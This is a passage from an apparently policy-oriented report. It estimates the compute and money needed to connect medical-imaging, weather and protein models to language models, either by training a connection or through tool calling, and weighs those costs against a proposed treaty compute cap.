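ELIXR was much worse at answering questions. On a standard set, it got 58.7% right overall, with 69.3% on closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, and 37.9% on open ones. On a second set, it got 64.5% right on whether a finding was present, 41.0% on where it was, and 25.0% on its size, severity or type. Xu and colleagues also had it check 48 reports, after planting errors in about two-thirds of them. It judged about 60% correctly, but raised a false alarm on nearly half of the unaltered reports. One likely reason is that ELIXR learned only to write the conclusions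 of reports and had no instruction tuning.

### Assistants that start from text-trained encoders

*LLaVA-Med* (2023), the best-known early medical assistant, took less compute to train than many of the clean cases, but it relied more on work that others had already done. The paper reports training in under 15 hours on eight A100s, which is at most 120 GPU-hours, or 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP. The data came from figures and captions in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and GPT-4 turned the captions into conversations.

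*Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), a review, describes LLaVA-Med as trained in the same two stages as LLaVA, with 600,000 captioned images for alignment and 60,000 images with several rounds of questions and answers for instruction tuning. The developers started from LLaVA, which already had a CLIP encoder and a working connection to a language model. Their 120 GPU-hours went to teaching an image assistant medicine, which is easier than giving language to a model that has none. After further training on three standard sets of medical questions, LLaVA-Med beat earlier systems on some measures.

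| System | Did the encoder learn from text first? | Paired examples | Parts trained | FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO with Vicuna-7B | no | 146,909 | connection, language model | 2.8 × 10^19 (estimate) | F-score 31.9 on 14 findings |
| MAIRA-2 | no | 510,848 | connection, language model | 1.9 × 10^20 (estimate) | radiologist accepted 91% of sentences in 20 reports |
| ELIXR | no | up to 894,000 | text encoder, query transformer, probably the image encoder | not reported | 58.7% of questions right |
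| LLaVA-Med | yes | 600,000 captions; 60,000 images with conversations | projection, language model | up to 5.4 × 10^19 | beat earlier systems on some measures |

Google's MedGemma is a more recent assistant of the same kind. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that accepts images, which has 4 billion parameters and builds on Gemma 3, a general model. Its 400-million-parameter encoder is a medical version of SigLIP, so it isn't a clean case either. The report claims strong results on questions about medical images compared with Med-Gemini, a much larger system. Anyone can download MedGemma, so a developer who wants an X-ray assistant may no longer need to connect an imaging model to a language model.

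Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope, have had similar assistants since PathChat appeared in *Nature* in 2024. Several successors try to learn from how pathologists work. *PathStream* (2026) cites one project that trains on videos and another that uses records of how experts examine slides. Pathology teams have good reason to look for new kinds of data because, as Pérez-García and colleagues note, text rarely accompanies pathology images.

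*TeamPath* (2025) presents a pathology assistant that answers questions and describes tissue, among other tasks, and automatically chooses a method for each request. The paper points out that researchers have done little to test how such systems work alongside pathologists. A high score on a set of questions is weak evidence that a pathologist would make better diagnoses with the assistant's help.

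### Why X-rays are an easy case

A radiologist normally writes a report on every chest X-ray, so hospitals have already paid for the text. MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, contains 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations, with a report for each examination. At ten minutes per report and $100 an hour, commissioning those reports would cost about $3.8 million. Xu and colleagues obtained another 650,000 X-rays from six other hospitals without paying experts to label them for the project. By contrast, experts have described only a small fraction of known proteins.

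Developers can also reuse software written for photographs. An ordinary image encoder can process an X-ray, and RAD-DINO's report writer, MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Med all adapt LLaVA's design. For X-rays, replacing a general encoder with a medical one takes little new engineering. Because of these savings, the cost of a retrofit in medical imaging is a low estimate for fields with less text and more unusual data.

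### What still costs money

Privacy rules limit who can use the reports. Pérez-García and colleagues name these rules as one reason that few public collections pair medical images with text. MAIRA-2 relied partly on a private collection from American hospitals. Even public data can come with restrictions. When Hyland and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword 131,558 reports to get more training text, they used a private installation to keep patients' data off public servers.

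Reports also need cleaning, because radiologists often compare a scan with an earlier one, and a system that sees only the current scan learns to write such comparisons anyway. When Bannur and colleagues trained a version of MAIRA-2 without the earlier scans, it produced false comparisons about as often as comparisons appear in real reports. Supplying the earlier scan helped but added another 1,369 vectors to the input.

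Cleaning reports can also remove useful information. Bannur and colleagues used GPT-4 to split reports into single observations and delete speculation. In a check on the Boston reports, this removed over 96% of mentions of pneumonia, because radiologists usually describe pneumonia as suspected.

Experts had to draw the boxes that show where each finding is. MAIRA-2 trained on 72,226 reports with boxes. At five minutes per report and $100 an hour, drawing them would cost about $600,000, a thousand times the estimate for compute. Without the boxes, a system could still write reports, but doctors would find the reports harder to check.

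Three-dimensional scans are the one case here where compute could become a serious expense. If a CT scan has 300 slices and the encoder treats each slice like an X-ray, the language model receives about 411,000 vectors for one patient. At that length, attention takes over ten times as much compute as the rest of a 7-billion-parameter language model. Even with the language model frozen, one pass over 100,000 scans would cost around $46,000 and take about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is still only 1.4% of the MIRI cap. A query transformer could reduce the vectors to a few dozen, but it might lose a small tumour that appears in only a few slices.

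Clinical evaluation takes far more work than the published tests did. One radiologist did most of the review of MAIRA-2, and one radiologist graded ELIXR's answers. Having three radiologists spend ten minutes on each of 2,000 reports would cost $100,000, and a trial with real patients would cost more. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that some systems can do without the scan, so evaluators also have to check that a system is reading it. A company that wants to sell its system to hospitals can't avoid these expenses. A developer who only wants to add language to a model trained under the exemption can skip the clinical evaluation, and would pay the same for compute.

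## What has it cost to connect weather models to language?

*Aquilon*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes the one clear case of a retrofit in weather. Its abstract gives no training time, number of examples or scores, so any cost figure for this kind of retrofit is an estimate. Other weather systems that use language either have no forecasting model or were trained on weather and language together. Those with published hardware details used eight GPUs and probably took no more than about 2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, or 0.02% of the MIRI cap.

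For developers of these systems, getting enough compute is less of a problem than turning the state of the atmosphere into something a language model can use and finding text that describes it in detail.

### Why weather is harder

Aurora, a large weather model from Microsoft, predicts four quantities at or near the surface and five more at each of 13 heights, according to *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon. That is 69 numbers for every point on the map. A global grid with 0.25-degree spacing has about a million points, so the weather at a single moment takes about 72 million numbers. Time adds a fourth dimension, because forecasters judge a storm partly by how fast it is changing.

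An ordinary image encoder expects three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so many developers have reduced weather data to a few variables, averaged them over a day and turned them into a colour image. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *MeteorPred* that this discards most of the atmosphere's vertical structure and hides rapid changes.

Text to pair with weather data is also hard to find. A radiologist's report covers one scan and a database entry covers one protein, but nobody writes a description of the air at every height across a continent. Public forecasts mostly cover local effects such as rain or frost. *Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Weather Prediction* (2025), a survey, calls matching different types of weather data a key challenge and says that mapping numbers to text makes it more complex. It suggests extracting weather events from news articles. *Earth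 Science Foundation Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that news and emergency bulletins are noisy, incomplete and uneven in reliability.

One advantage of weather data over protein data is that every number has a known meaning. A program can therefore write exact questions and answers from the data, such as which of two cities is windier, so nobody has to pay an expert to write them.

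### Aquilon, a true retrofit

Aquilon's developers took embeddings from already trained weather models, in a form small enough for a language model to accept. They also built software that generates questions and answers for tasks ranging from looking up a value to forecasting and detecting extreme events. The protein and X-ray systems have the same basic design.

The paper concludes that current models "only partially address" the problem and calls for better representations of the weather and richer training data. Software wrote the questions, so a shortage of simple examples probably doesn't explain the result.

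The embeddings are a more likely cause. A forecasting model needs embeddings that help it calculate the next state of the atmosphere, but it never has to identify a cold front or any other named feature. Shrinking the embeddings could also remove local detail, which matters if the user asks about a single town. Without scores for different encoders, nobody can tell how much each problem contributes.

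(A language model can also operate a forecasting model as a tool, an approach related to the agent framework that Varambally, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Zephyrus*, propose.)

### Systems that leave out the forecasting model

MeteorPred connects raw weather data directly to an image-language model. Its data comes from ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Tang and colleagues used five variables at 37 heights over China for 12 hours at a time, or 2,220 maps per example.

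They paired these maps with 371,703 severe weather warnings from 2023 and 2024 and 49,660 examples of normal weather, 421,363 in all. They kept only the time, place, type and severity of each warning, so 2,220 maps are paired with a few words of text.

Three small modules prepare the data for the language model. One gives more weight to hours when the weather changes quickly, another to the area named in the question, and the third to the variables and heights most relevant to the question. Tang and colleagues trained these modules and LoRA matrices in several open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

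The best of these, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, identified the type of warning 72.4% of the time and both type and severity 58.2% of the time. It did much worse when asked to list all the severe weather in China, scoring 2.1 out of 5. A score of 2 means the answer leaves out some places and gets only some of the warning types and levels right.

Even the better results need some caution. Gales make up 41.5% of the 2024 data, so a model that always answered "gale" would do fairly well on warning type. The best system answered 87.1% of yes-or-no questions about severe weather correctly, but always answering "yes" would score 88% if those questions had the same mix of weather as the 2024 data. No model exceeded 6% accuracy on snowstorms, which are rare in the data.

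GPT-4o scored 0.19 out of 100 on the yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score about 50. The low score probably comes from a problem with the format of its answers or with the scoring. GPT-4o also received a simplified picture, so its results aren't a fair baseline.

In these tests, MeteorPred's input is 12 hours of ERA5 data on the actual weather, starting when the warning was issued, so the system doesn't forecast the weather itself. It learns which warning a local office gave, based on weather the office hadn't yet seen. To use it for real warnings, a developer would have to supply the next 12 hours from a forecasting model.

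Tang and colleagues trained on eight A800s but don't say for how long. They went through the 213,481 examples in the 2023 data three times, with a limit of 9,500 tokens per example. By the 4ND formula, that is at most 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 120 H100-hours, which would cost about $540.

For CLLMate, an earlier project, developers extracted weather events from news articles, organised them into a network of related facts and linked them to historical weather data, as Zhao and colleagues describe. Tang and colleagues count 41,000 text events in it, about a tenth as many as in their own dataset. Its questions are multiple-choice, so they are easy to mark but are a weak test of whether a system can write a forecast.

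Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherSyn*, trained a system that takes coloured maps of 12 surface variables around one of 31 American cities and writes a forecast report for the next four days. The training text came from summaries by professional forecasters. After Zheng and colleagues dropped reports that were too close together in time or covered too few days, they had 6,344 pairs of maps and reports from five years, about one for every nine days in each city.

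Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on these pairs, then used it to write 40 new reports for each set of maps. Another language model, with 72 billion parameters, checked which daily forecasts agreed with the original. They assembled the correct forecasts whose wording varied most into new reports, which brought the training set to 20,412. Finally, they trained the system to prefer its more accurate reports to its less accurate ones.

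They used eight A800s and again don't say for how long. If each example had 4,000 tokens, the two rounds of fine-tuning took about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than four hours on one H100. If each check used 1,500 tokens, checking roughly 250,000 generated reports would have taken 5.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 39 H100-hours and $170.

The extra reports raised the system's F-score, which is based on claims such as "colder" or "a cold front is coming", from 0.55 to 0.59. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a general model with no special weather training, scored 0.60 after seeing two examples. That result is from Zheng and colleagues' own tests, although they say their retrained system beats leading commercial models. Experts ranked Gemini and the retrained system about equally.

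### Training radar and language together

*Omni-Weather* (Zhou, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes one model trained to produce both radar images and text. The model can predict a storm's next twelve radar images from the previous ten, estimate a radar image from satellite data, or write an assessment of a radar forecast.

The weather model builds on Bagel-7B-MoT, a general model that already handled text and images. The main network had trouble learning how storms move, so the researchers added an encoder based on EarthFormer, an existing radar forecasting model. They trained the whole system on eight H200s for 20,000 steps. The paper doesn't give the training time, but if each GPU processed 30,000 tokens per step, training took 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 140 hours on a single H100.

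The resulting model was about as accurate as specialised radar models. It got 0.384 on a score that counts correctly predicted rain against misses and false alarms, compared with 0.389 for EarthFormer and 0.384 for CasCast, both specialised models. When it wrote out its reasoning before predicting, its images looked more realistic but its score fell to 0.353.

Omni-Weather can't show what a retrofit costs, because its training combines learning about radar with learning to discuss it. Neither can MeteorPred or WeatherSyn, because they don't use anything from a trained forecasting model. Aquilon has the right design for measuring the cost of a retrofit, but no published cost. The other systems help only with estimating how much compute the language side needs. Omni-Weather was also designed from the start to produce text, so an exemption for models that don't generate language wouldn't cover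 it.

### Language as an input to a forecast

The best evidence on language input comes from AGCD, the system described earlier that uses text to change a weather model's output. Wu and colleagues tested it on four forecasting networks and found lower errors with all of them, though the size of the improvement varied widely.

On the finer of two grids, adding text to Pangu-Weather's network reduced the error in six-hour forecasts of pressure patterns about five kilometres up by 21%, from 74.4 to 58.7. For ClimaX, a more general weather and climate model, the error fell by only 5%, from 32.8 to 31.1. ClimaX without text was much more accurate than Pangu-Weather with it, so choosing a better network mattered more than adding text. On the coarser grid, text reduced the error in near-surface temperature by 28% for ClimaX and 1% for Pangu-Weather.

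The gain depended on what the descriptions contained. With an empty description, the new decoder's forecasts were slightly worse than the original network's. On the coarser grid, descriptions of surface temperature, wind and temperature higher in the atmosphere reduced the error for pressure patterns by 1%, and adding a description of the pressure pattern itself brought the reduction to 14%. The language system's descriptions seem to have helped the forecasting network use features of the map that it had not been using.

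Wu and colleagues trained every network on the same schedule, whether or not it included the text system. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of text during training, but doesn't show what it would cost to add text to a finished forecasting model.

Generating the descriptions also takes compute. Wu and colleagues used one AI system to describe each variable, another to combine the descriptions one at a time, and a third to check the result. With four variables, that is at least nine calls for each weather snapshot. Assuming one description every six hours, 1,500 tokens per call and a language model with 8 billion parameters, describing the training data from 1979 to 2016 would take 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP and cost about $40. The system also has to update its description at every six-hour step of a longer forecast, so it continues to need compute for descriptions after training.

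### Compared with training a forecasting model

Training a model like Aurora on ten passes through 38 years of hourly weather data would take roughly 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP. This estimate assumes that the model has one billion parameters, cuts the global grid into patches of four points by four, and divides the atmosphere into four layers, so each hourly snapshot becomes about 260,000 tokens. The years 1979 to 2016 contain about 333,000 hours, so one pass takes 5.2 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND formula.

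That is about 0.5% of the MIRI cap. Aurora also trained on other data, including climate simulations and the output of conventional forecasting systems, so its total could be several times higher, but that would still be far below the cap. Weather models of this size don't need an exemption. The exemption could matter for much larger models, since one with 100 billion parameters would reach the cap after about 20 passes through the same 38 years of data.

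The same assumptions give a compute estimate for a retrofit like Aquilon. A developer could use MeteorPred's 213,481 training examples, each with the weather at one moment. They all come from 2023, which had 8,760 hours, so many examples can share stored embeddings, and the forecasting model needs to process each hour only once. Processing the whole year would take 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

If a query transformer then reduces each moment to 1,000 vectors, eight passes through a frozen language model with 8 billion parameters would take 7 × 10^19 FLOP. Allowing for the compute to train the query transformer, the total is about 10^20 FLOP, or 70 H100-hours at a little over $300. That total is 2% of the compute used to train the forecasting model.

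Without the query transformer, the language model would process 260,000 vectors per example. One pass would then take about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, mostly for attention, and cost around $41,000. That compute is more than twice what was used to train the forecasting model, but only 1.3% of the MIRI cap. Compressing the weather data well therefore lowers the cost more than any saving on GPUs.

| System | Use of a forecasting model | Examples with text | Reported hardware | Training FLOP (estimate) | Result |
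|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquilon | embeddings from finished models | not reported | not reported | 10^20 for a similar design | task partly solved |
| MeteorPred | none | 213,481 in training | eight A800s | up to 1.7 × 10^20 | 72.4% on warning type; 2.1 out of 5 on nationwide lists |
| WeatherSyn | none | 6,344, expanded to 20,412 | eight A800s | 5 × 10^18, plus 5.5 × 10^19 for checks | F-score 0.59 |
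| Omni-Weather | trained jointly with language | not reported | eight H200s, 20,000 steps | 2 × 10^20 | 0.384 on rain prediction |

### Data or representation?

In MeteorPred, Tang and colleagues trained a system on only 5,000 examples. It got 42.7% of warning types right without their three modules for representing weather data, and 57.2% with them. Using the full training set as well raised this to 72.4%. If the tests were equally difficult, the modules improved accuracy roughly as much as training on 43 times more examples.

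Keeping more of the original data helped too. The supplement to the conference version, *MeteorPred* (2026), compares systems trained on the same 5,000 examples with different lengths of weather data. The score for nationwide lists rose from 1.1 out of 5 with one hour of data to 1.7 with 12 hours. Systems that average the weather over a day lose this information before training begins.

The dataset also covers less distinct weather than its number of examples suggests. Its 213,481 examples come from one year, which is about 24 for every hour, and many describe the same weather. The 3,204 snowstorm warnings may have come from a few dozen storms. A developer could add older warnings or other countries' records, but spending more money wouldn't increase the number of snowstorms that occur.

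For questions with answers already in the data, such as where it is windiest, the main obstacle is probably how the weather data is represented to the language model. Software can generate any number of these questions, yet Aquilon only partly solved its task. For explanations and written forecasts, a shortage of detailed text is also an obstacle. WeatherSyn improved when it was given more varied descriptions of the same weather. When Zheng and colleagues replaced its maps of current conditions with conventional forecasts for the coming days, its reports became more accurate as the forecasts extended further ahead. A forecasting model could therefore contribute something the language model lacks, even if the developer only provides its output as maps and doesn't use its embeddings.

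## Can a language interface be added with no training at all?

A language interface can be added with no training if a capable language model already exists. The language model can use tool calling to run the scientific model as a program and read the results. Neither model's parameters change, so the training compute is zero. The developer pays only for the code that connects the two models and for the computing used each time someone asks a question.

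Tool calling works well when a short program can get the answer from the scientific model's output. It does much worse on questions that need expert judgement, and it can't use information that the scientific model holds only in its embeddings.

### How tool calling works

Suppose a user asks, "Will Madrid or Rome be warmer in two days?"

1. The developer's software sends the language model the question, along with written instructions for each tool, such as the name of the function that runs the weather model.
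2. The language model writes a short program that finds both cities on the map, runs the weather model forward 48 hours in six-hour steps, and prints two temperatures.
3. A server runs the program.
4. The server sends back the two temperatures as text, or an error message if the program failed.
5. The language model reads this text and either writes more code or answers the user.

The language model sees only what its program printed. The full forecast would be far too long to put in a prompt.

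Tool calling doesn't require the developer to have either model's parameters, because companies can host both models and take requests from customers. Training a connection, by contrast, requires at least the gradients from the language model. For language input, tool calling can control a generator only through the settings it already has, such as ESM3's keywords.

### Zephyrus

Varambally and colleagues built Zephyrus, the most thoroughly tested system of this kind for weather. It is an agent, meaning its language model works in repeated steps and chooses each one. Its tools are an archive of past weather, a map service that converts place names to coordinates, a table of climate statistics, a climate simulator, and Stormer, a neural forecasting model. One version writes a single program and reports its output. Another reads the output of its code and can write more, for up to 20 rounds.

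The test has 2,230 questions from 49 tasks, ranging from looking up a temperature to writing a three-month global outlook. With GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, the single-program version got 58.5% right and the multi-round version got 61.2%. Without tools, the same model got 17%. Tools raised the scores of all five language models tested, by between 28 and 44 percentage points.

| Difficulty | Questions | Correct, across agents |
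|---|---|---|
| Easy (mostly looking up and comparing data) | 793 | 76.2% to 90.9% |
| Medium (mostly short forecasts) | 472 | 49.3% to 63.5% |
| Hard (extreme weather, written reports, simulations) | 965 | 14.2% to 37.7% |

The comparison with text-only answers overstates the benefit of the tools, because without them the language model received no weather data and had to guess. Much of the improvement therefore came from the data, and a smaller part from Stormer. In a test on half the questions with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, removing Stormer lowered the score from 56.7% to 44.3%. Removing the map service lowered it further, to 37.2%. Stormer mattered most on medium questions, where the score fell from 62.0% to 28.4% without it.

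Varambally and colleagues also replaced Stormer with a perfect forecaster, which returned the weather that later occurred. The score on medium questions rose from 60.5% to 83.2%, but the score on hard questions fell from 37.8% to 34.7%. (According to the paper, this test also used gpt-oss-120b, but the Stormer scores almost exactly match GPT-5-Mini's.) On the hard questions, the language model's use of the forecast was a bigger problem than the forecast's accuracy, so a better scientific model would probably not have helped much.

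In one failure, for example, Zephyrus had to predict extreme weather over the next 42 hours, and its programs searched for the lowest air pressure anywhere on Earth. They found a storm near the Bering Sea, so Zephyrus warned of danger in Alaska and eastern Russia. The storm it should have reported hit more than 15 American states, but its pressure was less extreme and the programs never checked that region. Zephyrus also sometimes used the climate simulator for short forecasts, although its instructions recommended Stormer.

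Written reports were the weakest area. The best average score was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, which measured how well a report's claims agreed with those in an official report. Reports on the continental United States reached 0.43, but every system failed completely on the three-month global outlooks. All five language models date from 2025, so current models might do better, although GPT-5.2, the newest of the five, scored slightly lower overall than GPT-5-Mini.

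### What each question costs

Suppose answering a question takes three calls to a language model with 100 billion parameters, and each call involves 15,000 tokens of instructions, results and reasoning. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 9 × 10^15 FLOP, which costs about three cents on an H100 at 40% utilisation. Utilisation can be far lower when a model writes its answer one token at a time, so the cost might be ten times as high.

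Running the scientific model can cost about as much. A two-week forecast takes 56 six-hour steps. With a model of the size assumed earlier for Aurora, those steps require 2.9 × 10^16 FLOP and cost nine cents. Zephyrus's climate simulator takes about 25 seconds to simulate five days on an A100, which would cost around three cents at the H100 price.

A question that needs a long forecast would therefore cost roughly 10 to 40 cents. After about 750 to 3,000 such questions, the developer would have spent the $300 estimated for training a connection like Aquilon's. A developer with millions of questions might save money by training a connection, if it answered them equally well.

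### Writing the interface code

A language model can now write much of the interface too. *Paper2Agent* (Miao, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to turn the software published with research papers into tools. In one case, the system produced 22 tools for AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity. This took about three hours on a laptop, without human help.

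With these tools, an agent correctly answered all 15 questions from AlphaGenome's tutorial and all 15 new ones. Claude Code got 21 of the 30 right when it had AlphaGenome's code but not the finished tools. The sample questions mostly ask for one number from AlphaGenome's output, so the test shows that the interface is reliable but gives little evidence about biological reasoning.

In a harder case, the agent had to do more than read off a number. It had to say which gene explains why a certain DNA variant is associated with cholesterol levels. It chose SORT1, while AlphaGenome's developers had emphasised two other genes. AlphaGenome gave all three extremely high scores, and the agent preferred SORT1 partly because its protein is known to help release cholesterol-carrying particles, a fact that came from outside AlphaGenome's predictions.

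Miao and colleagues warn that their method can't make reliable tools from incomplete or badly documented code. This matters less for the developer of an exempt model, who knows the code and can fix it. Even if an engineer spent a week checking the tools, the labour would cost about $6,000, well below the earlier estimate of $25,000 to $50,000 for a demonstration with a trained connection. *Code2MCP* (2025) describes a similar system that has converted software for protein design and fluid dynamics into tools.

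### Agents with many tools

Chemists were early users of this approach. In 2023, ChemCrow gave a language model expert tools for planning and analysing chemical work. *Biomni* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2025) did the same for biomedicine on a much larger scale, with 150 tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Its language model picks the tools that seem relevant, writes a plan and carries it out in code, usually in 6 to 24 steps.

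On questions that require searching biological databases, Biomni scored 74.4%, about the same as human experts (74.7%). A simpler agent that could also write code scored 40.8%. On 52 very difficult exam questions, Biomni got about nine right, and the language model alone got three. These gains show the value of tools in general, but many of Biomni's tools are database searches and ordinary analysis software, which an exemption based on output type wouldn't concern.

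Developers can reuse an interface with a new language model or a new agent. *S1-NexusAgent* (2026) reports 76.1% on Biomni's own test tasks using Claude 4.5 Sonnet, up from 66.9% for the best earlier system. The newer language model may account for some of that increase. *BioDyad* (2026) takes its biomedical tools and data from Biomni, so its developers avoided most of the work of assembling them. Forecasters use the same arrangement in other fields. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* treats a language model that coordinates specialised forecasting models as one of the standard designs.

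### Outputs or embeddings?

A tool gives the language model the scientific model's final output, while a trained connection gives it embeddings from inside the scientific model. Embeddings can contain more information than the output, but the language model has to learn to use them.

On common questions about proteins, giving a language model text from tools has worked better than using a trained connection. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Tokenization*, asked language models about proteins' functions, the biological pathways they belong to and where in the cell they are found. Evolla, which has a trained connection, scored 59.9 out of 100 from the protein alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model from Google, scored 87.2 from only a text summary produced by standard biology software. Evolla scored 74.0 from the summary alone and 70.5 from the summary and the protein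 together.

However, the software mostly searches databases for known protein segments and for similar proteins already described by biologists. It used a neural model only when those searches found nothing. The experiment shows that looking up related proteins works better than a trained connection when those relatives are well studied. It doesn't test proteins without well-studied relatives, where a large protein model would have the most to add.

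The choice matters little if the scientific model's output already contains the answer, such as tomorrow's temperature, but a great deal if the model has no suitable output. The X-ray encoder RAD-DINO, for example, outputs only embeddings, which a tool would return to the language model as a long list of unexplained numbers. The developer could train a small classifier for each property and offer the classifiers as tools, but would have to know in advance what users will ask.

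### Embeddings in a prompt

In *Can LLMs Reason Over Non-Text Modalities in a Training-Free Manner?*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 embeddings of molecules from a chemistry model called Uni-Mol, without any training to connect the two models. In the prompt, they listed example molecules with a measured property, such as how well each dissolves in water, and asked for the value for a new molecule.

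One method compresses each embedding to 20 numbers and writes them in the prompt as text, so it works with any language model that accepts text. Another multiplies the embedding by a grid of random numbers to make it the same length as the language model's own vectors, then shifts and stretches the result to match their average and spread. This method needs access to the model's input layer. The table shows the typical error of each method on two sets of solubility data, where lower is better.

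| What the language model received | ESOL | AqSolDB |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical structure written as text | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Embedding as 20 numbers | 1.11 | 2.91 |
| Embedding as one matched vector | 1.24 | 3.25 |
| Random noise | 1.41 | 3.95 |

Both methods beat random noise, so the language model got some information from the embeddings. But on four of the five datasets tested, the ordinary written structure gave better results than either method. Adding a matched vector to the written structure raised the correlation with the true ESOL values from 0.465 to 0.542, but adding random noise raised it to 0.540. The gain seems to have come from something other than the chemistry in the vector.

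The matching takes about two seconds on an ordinary processor. In a separate comparison on ESOL, the method had an error of 1.14, compared with 0.48 for the best trained system, which took about two weeks to train on two to four GPUs. The method also needs examples with known answers in the prompt, and with fewer than ten, most versions were close to guessing. For now, it can estimate a property with little computation, but it is a poor substitute for a trained connection.

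### Why a training limit doesn't apply

Neither a limit on training nor a test based on output type can prevent tool calling. Tool calling involves no training, and Stormer produces the same kind of output when Zephyrus runs it as it does on its own.

To restrict this route, a government would have to control who can use one of the two models, or what they may use it for. Banning the interface code would be hard to enforce, since a programming agent can write it in an afternoon. But the code is useful only with a language model that can already write programs and interpret the results, and a compute cap can restrict the training of such a model.

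## What would it cost if no trained language model could be used?

A developer without an existing language model would have to train one, which would usually cost far more than connecting it to the scientific model. Training a language model that can describe proteins in fluent sentences might cost only a few hundred dollars in computing. Training one like those research teams now connect to scientific models would cost millions of dollars and use about as much compute as the MIRI draft treaty allows for a single run.

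Almost all the low costs in the earlier sections exclude the cost of training a language model, because the teams used models that other organisations had already trained. Recent projects also use existing models. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes a generator that produces protein structures from written descriptions. Two frozen language models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, each with about 8 billion parameters, process the text, and two small networks with about 9 million parameters in total pass the result to the generator.

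The main exception is the photograph-matching system by Jose and colleagues, who trained a new text encoder along with the connection, but that system can't generate sentences. The low prices for training data also depend on existing language models, which generated many of the questions and explanations.

### The connection and the language model

Training the connection in the protein system from Fesser and colleagues took at most 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 240 H100-hours, which would cost about $1,100. The system's language model was the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, training the language model took 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, at least 2,500 times as much as training the connection.

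The table compares the same connection made with five different language models. The first is a made-up example. MobileLLM-R1 is a family of small reasoning models from Meta. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) released the models, along with their data sources and training recipe, in *MobileLLM-R1*. The third is an unnamed model that the European Commission (2025) uses to illustrate the formula. The figures for Qwen3-8B come from *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025).

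| Language model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Compared with the connection | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up example | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^21 | 18 times | $19,000 |
| MobileLLM-R1, largest version | 949 million | 4.2 trillion | 2.4 × 10^22 | 70 times | $76,000 |
| European Commission's example | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | 220 times | $240,000 |
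| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2,500 times | $2.7 million |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 5,200 times | $5.6 million |

These prices assume 40% utilisation and a single successful run, so a real project could cost much more. Another of the Commission's examples, a language model with 1 billion parameters, took 370,000 H100-hours to train, which would cost $1.7 million today. The Commission converts this to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. By the 6ND formula, using that much compute would require training on 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as Qwen3 used. Much of the GPU time was probably spent on something the formula leaves out, such as running a larger model to teach the small one.

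The training compute in the first row of the table is also small by current standards. According to the European Commission, developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a 1-billion-parameter model on a large dataset, which implies about 17 trillion tokens. Choosing the data carefully can reduce the compute needed. The largest MobileLLM-R1 model matches or beats Qwen3's 600-million-parameter version on several reasoning tests, with less than a fifth of the training compute.

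Training the language model doesn't always take most of the compute. Evolla's developers used roughly 5 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP to teach a very large system about proteins, almost as much as it took to train the Commission's example. For a retrofit on that scale, training a small language model first would only about double the compute.

### How small can the language model be?

A very small language model may be enough for writing descriptions. *Prot2Text-V2* (Fei, Chatziannastasis and colleagues, 2025) compares systems that describe what a protein does. An earlier system, Prot2Text, writes its descriptions with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. The paper also tests a system that combines the same kinds of protein encoder with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Both scores in this table are out of 100.

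| System | Overlap with the reference description | Grade from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Prot2Text, with GPT-2 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| Similar encoders, with Llama 3.1 | 49.0 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 reading the protein's letters as text, with no encoder | 32.2 | 31.0 |
| Prot2Text-V2, with Llama 3.1 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

Using a language model at least five times larger made almost no difference when the encoders were similar, while removing the encoder made results much worse. Similarly, SEPIT answered closed questions about proteins almost as well with 1.1 billion parameters as with 7 billion. Prot2Text-V2 did better than the other systems with Llama 3.1, but it also has a different connection and an extra stage of contrastive training.

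Training a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 100 billion tokens would take 7.4 × 10^19 FLOP and cost about $240. If such a model were good enough to describe proteins, the language model would cost less than the connection.

However, the test may be easier than it looks. Prot2Text reproduced the reference description word for word for 32% of the proteins, so many of the descriptions probably use stock phrases. A model can learn those phrases without being able to answer a follow-up question. Fei and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores may not fully reflect whether a description is correct, and they did no laboratory tests.

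Reasoning needs a bigger model. Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of MobileLLM-R1 on the same worked solutions in mathematics, science and programming, and measured the percentage of problems each solved.

| Parameters | Competition mathematics | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 4.8% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
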